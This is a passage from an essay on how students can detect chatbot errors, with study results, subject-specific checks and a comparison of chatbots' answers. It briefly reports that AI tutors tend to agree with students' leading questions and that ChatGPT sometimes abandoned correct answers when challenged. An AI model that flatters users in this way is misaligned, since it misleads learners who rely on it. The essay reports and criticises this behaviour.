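| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
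| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. This is evidence that they were better at telling answers to complete prompts from answers to incomplete ones, because pupils who had just become more suspicious would have doubted both. The evidence that they were better at telling the prompts apart is weaker, because that difference could be due to chance.

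Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also taught pupils to notice when an answer didn't meet a task's goal, which may not help with an answer that is complete but contains a false statement. The pupils didn't practise looking things up.

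Programming teachers can let students practise on real errors because running the code often exposes them. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, a 2026 paper, describes an assignment at the University of Auckland in which a model produced faulty code by design. The instructors warned students to expect mistakes, and 897 of the 917 who took part solved at least two of the five tasks, the number required for credit. This shows that the exercise is workable in a large class. Nobody tested whether the students became better at spotting errors afterwards.

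Students who are told to look for errors can still miss many of them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students in a power engineering course had to find three errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1. Eleven found all three and seven found none. In total, they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could consult a model that usually got the questions wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right. Marks for careful work might likewise make students try harder without giving them the knowledge to find the mistakes.

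### Should students learn the basics first?

The case for teaching students the basics before allowing them to use a chatbot is that they need knowledge to judge its answers, and relying on it can keep them from acquiring that knowledge. Earlier evidence supports both points. Mathematics learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback, and Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in a later exam.

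Beginners may also gain less from right explanations than they lose from wrong ones. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, students were not reliably more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones. The trial may have missed a small benefit from correct explanations, and if explanations are nearly always correct, even a small benefit could outweigh the occasional harm.

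The usual argument against keeping chatbots out of the classroom is that students will use them anyway. Almost all British undergraduates already do, and keeping chatbots out may only leave students to learn to use them alone. Clerc and colleagues cite this existing use as a reason to teach practical skills as well as facts about AI.

Students can also go wrong by ignoring a chatbot's advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes. In 46 (14.6%), students ignored correct advice and answered wrongly, while in 13 they followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer. Teaching students to distrust a chatbot that is usually right can therefore do more harm than good. But these counts don't show that students are too suspicious in general, because they partly reflect how often ChatGPT was right.

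Teachers can't prevent students from using AI at home, but they can set tests that students must pass without help. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course that replaced lectures with AI-assisted study and weekly closed-book tests. The tests give students a reason to learn the material and a way to find out whether they have. Even so, nine of the 18 students surveyed said they rarely or only sometimes thought before asking AI, and seven said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when its explanation was wrong.

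None of these studies tested whether students who learned the basics first spot errors better than students who had a chatbot from the start. Until a study does, the sensible compromise is for students to practise judging answers on topics they have already studied and, where possible, to delay relying on a chatbot for new topics.

### One check for each subject

A student who tries a problem before asking a chatbot has something to compare its answer with. Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (*Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, 2024) tested this and other kinds of guidance with 356 people solving mathematics problems online. They found no significant difference in performance between them, but they didn't measure how well people detected errors. One student in the power engineering course solved the problem first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT,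 and didn't know how to proceed. In such cases, a check that doesn't require repeating the whole solution can help.

In algebra, a student can put the answer back into the equation. Suppose a chatbot says that the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 1 and 6. Substituting 1 gives

1 − 5 + 6 = 2

This should be 0, so the answer is wrong. The two numbers look plausible because they multiply to 6, but they should also add up to 5. The correct roots are 2 and 3.

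Substitution doesn't reveal a missing root, so the check would have succeeded even if the chatbot had given only 2. Nor does it show whether the chatbot turned a word problem into the wrong equation, so the student should put the answer back into the original question. One of Puppart and Aru's puzzles was about four people aged 3, 8, 12 and 14. Adding the age of one of them, Siiri, to either of two other people's ages gave a multiple of 5. ChatGPT concluded that Siiri was 14. Adding 14 to the other ages gives 17, 22 and 26, none of which is a multiple of 5, but 21 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

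In physics, a student can check an answer's units and then test it in an extreme case. Suppose a chatbot says that a ball dropped from height h lands at speed gh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying metres per second squared by metres gives metres squared per second squared, which isn't a unit of speed. The correct formula, ignoring air resistance, is √(2gh).

Students can use an extreme case to catch a wrong formula even when its units are right. Suppose the chatbot says that a block on a frictionless slope at an angle θ to the ground accelerates at g cos θ. On level ground, θ is 0 and cos θ is 1, so a block at rest would accelerate sideways at g, the same rate as a falling stone. The block should stay at rest, and the correct formula, g sin θ, gives an acceleration of 0.

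Neither test is likely to catch a wrong numerical factor. A solid cylinder rolling down a slope without slipping accelerates at ⅔ g sin θ, and a thin hollow one at ½ g sin θ. If a chatbot swapped the two, both formulas would still have the right units and give 0 on level ground. Students also have to remember to check. In another of Puppart and Aru's puzzles, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted the answer.

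In history, a student can trace a quotation to its source. To check the invented remark by Peel about a "hungry nation", she could search for those words in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, which is available online. If she finds nothing, she should leave the quotation out. If she finds it, she should read the speech around it, because Peel might have been repeating an opponent's argument in order to reject it.

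A failed search doesn't prove that a quotation is false. Reports of speeches in the 1840s were often not word for word, and a remark from a private letter wouldn't be in Hansard. A successful search can also mislead if it finds a website that copied the invented quotation. Even a genuine quotation can't settle whether the famine mattered more than the free-trade campaign. To judge that, a student needs to know what historians have argued, as the students who criticised chatbots' history essays in class did.

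In literature, the equivalent is to find the passage and read around it. Suppose a chatbot says that Macbeth's "Tomorrow, and tomorrow, and tomorrow" shows that he has given up. The words are in the play, and the speech sounds hopeless. But later in the same scene, a messenger reports that Birnam Wood seems to be moving, and Macbeth calls for the alarm bell and resolves to die in his armour. The chatbot's reading may still be defensible, but anyone defending it would have to explain why Macbeth goes out to fight.

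A student who reads only the text around the passage can miss evidence from elsewhere in the play. She also has to decide what the evidence means, and she may notice only the lines that support what she already thinks. As a second step, she can look for a passage that counts against the chatbot's interpretation, which is especially useful if she agreed with it from the start.

### Using a chatbot to check a chatbot

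Asking the same chatbot again is quick, but the chatbot often repeats its mistakes, as GPT-5.1 did on two of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions. Asking repeatedly works better when the errors vary. Respan (2026), a software vendor, summarises a study in which Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT each mathematics problem ten times and took the most common answer. This cut the error rate almost to zero in algebra but left it at 13% in statistics.

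Changing a question can reveal more about whether a chatbot's answer is right than asking the same question again. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested whether wrong answers could be detected from how a model responded to changes in the question, such as the removal of an influential keyword. This worked best when the model had the relevant knowledge but a word in the question had led it to the wrong answer. When the model lacked the knowledge, its right and wrong answers were harder to tell apart. The study used a trained program to interpret the responses, so a student who rewords a question once or twice would probably learn less.

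Challenging an answer is riskier, because a chatbot may abandon a right answer, as ChatGPT sometimes did in the American physics class. The Technical University of Munich's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026) recommends testing whether AI tutors keep correcting learners who cite an authority or seek reassurance. Bo and colleagues report that students often asked simple questions such as "is option c correct?", and that the tutor's tendency to agree made its replies unhelpful or misleading. Asking the full question in a new chat, without suggesting an answer, avoids some of this agreement.

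Nobody seems to have tested whether students judge answers better after asking a different chatbot. Indirect evidence suggests that the benefit is limited, because different models can make the same mistake, as GPT and Claude did with one circuit in Thota and colleagues' study. However, Zhu and colleagues' simulated readers judged mathematics answers better when they could see where alternative answers disagreed.

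Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time, even if they always make the same mistake when both are wrong. But if they make the same mistake on 5% of questions and each is wrong alone on a different 5%, they agree on 90% of questions, and about 94% of those answers are right (85 out of 90).

Disagreement is more informative in this example. When the two chatbots differ, the first one is wrong half the time, compared with 10% of the time overall. If a check finds 80% of errors and each missed error wastes an hour, it is worth spending up to 24 minutes checking the first answer after a disagreement, but less than three after an agreement. Comparing chatbots this way only works for questions with a fixed answer, since two chatbots can disagree about Macbeth without either being wrong.
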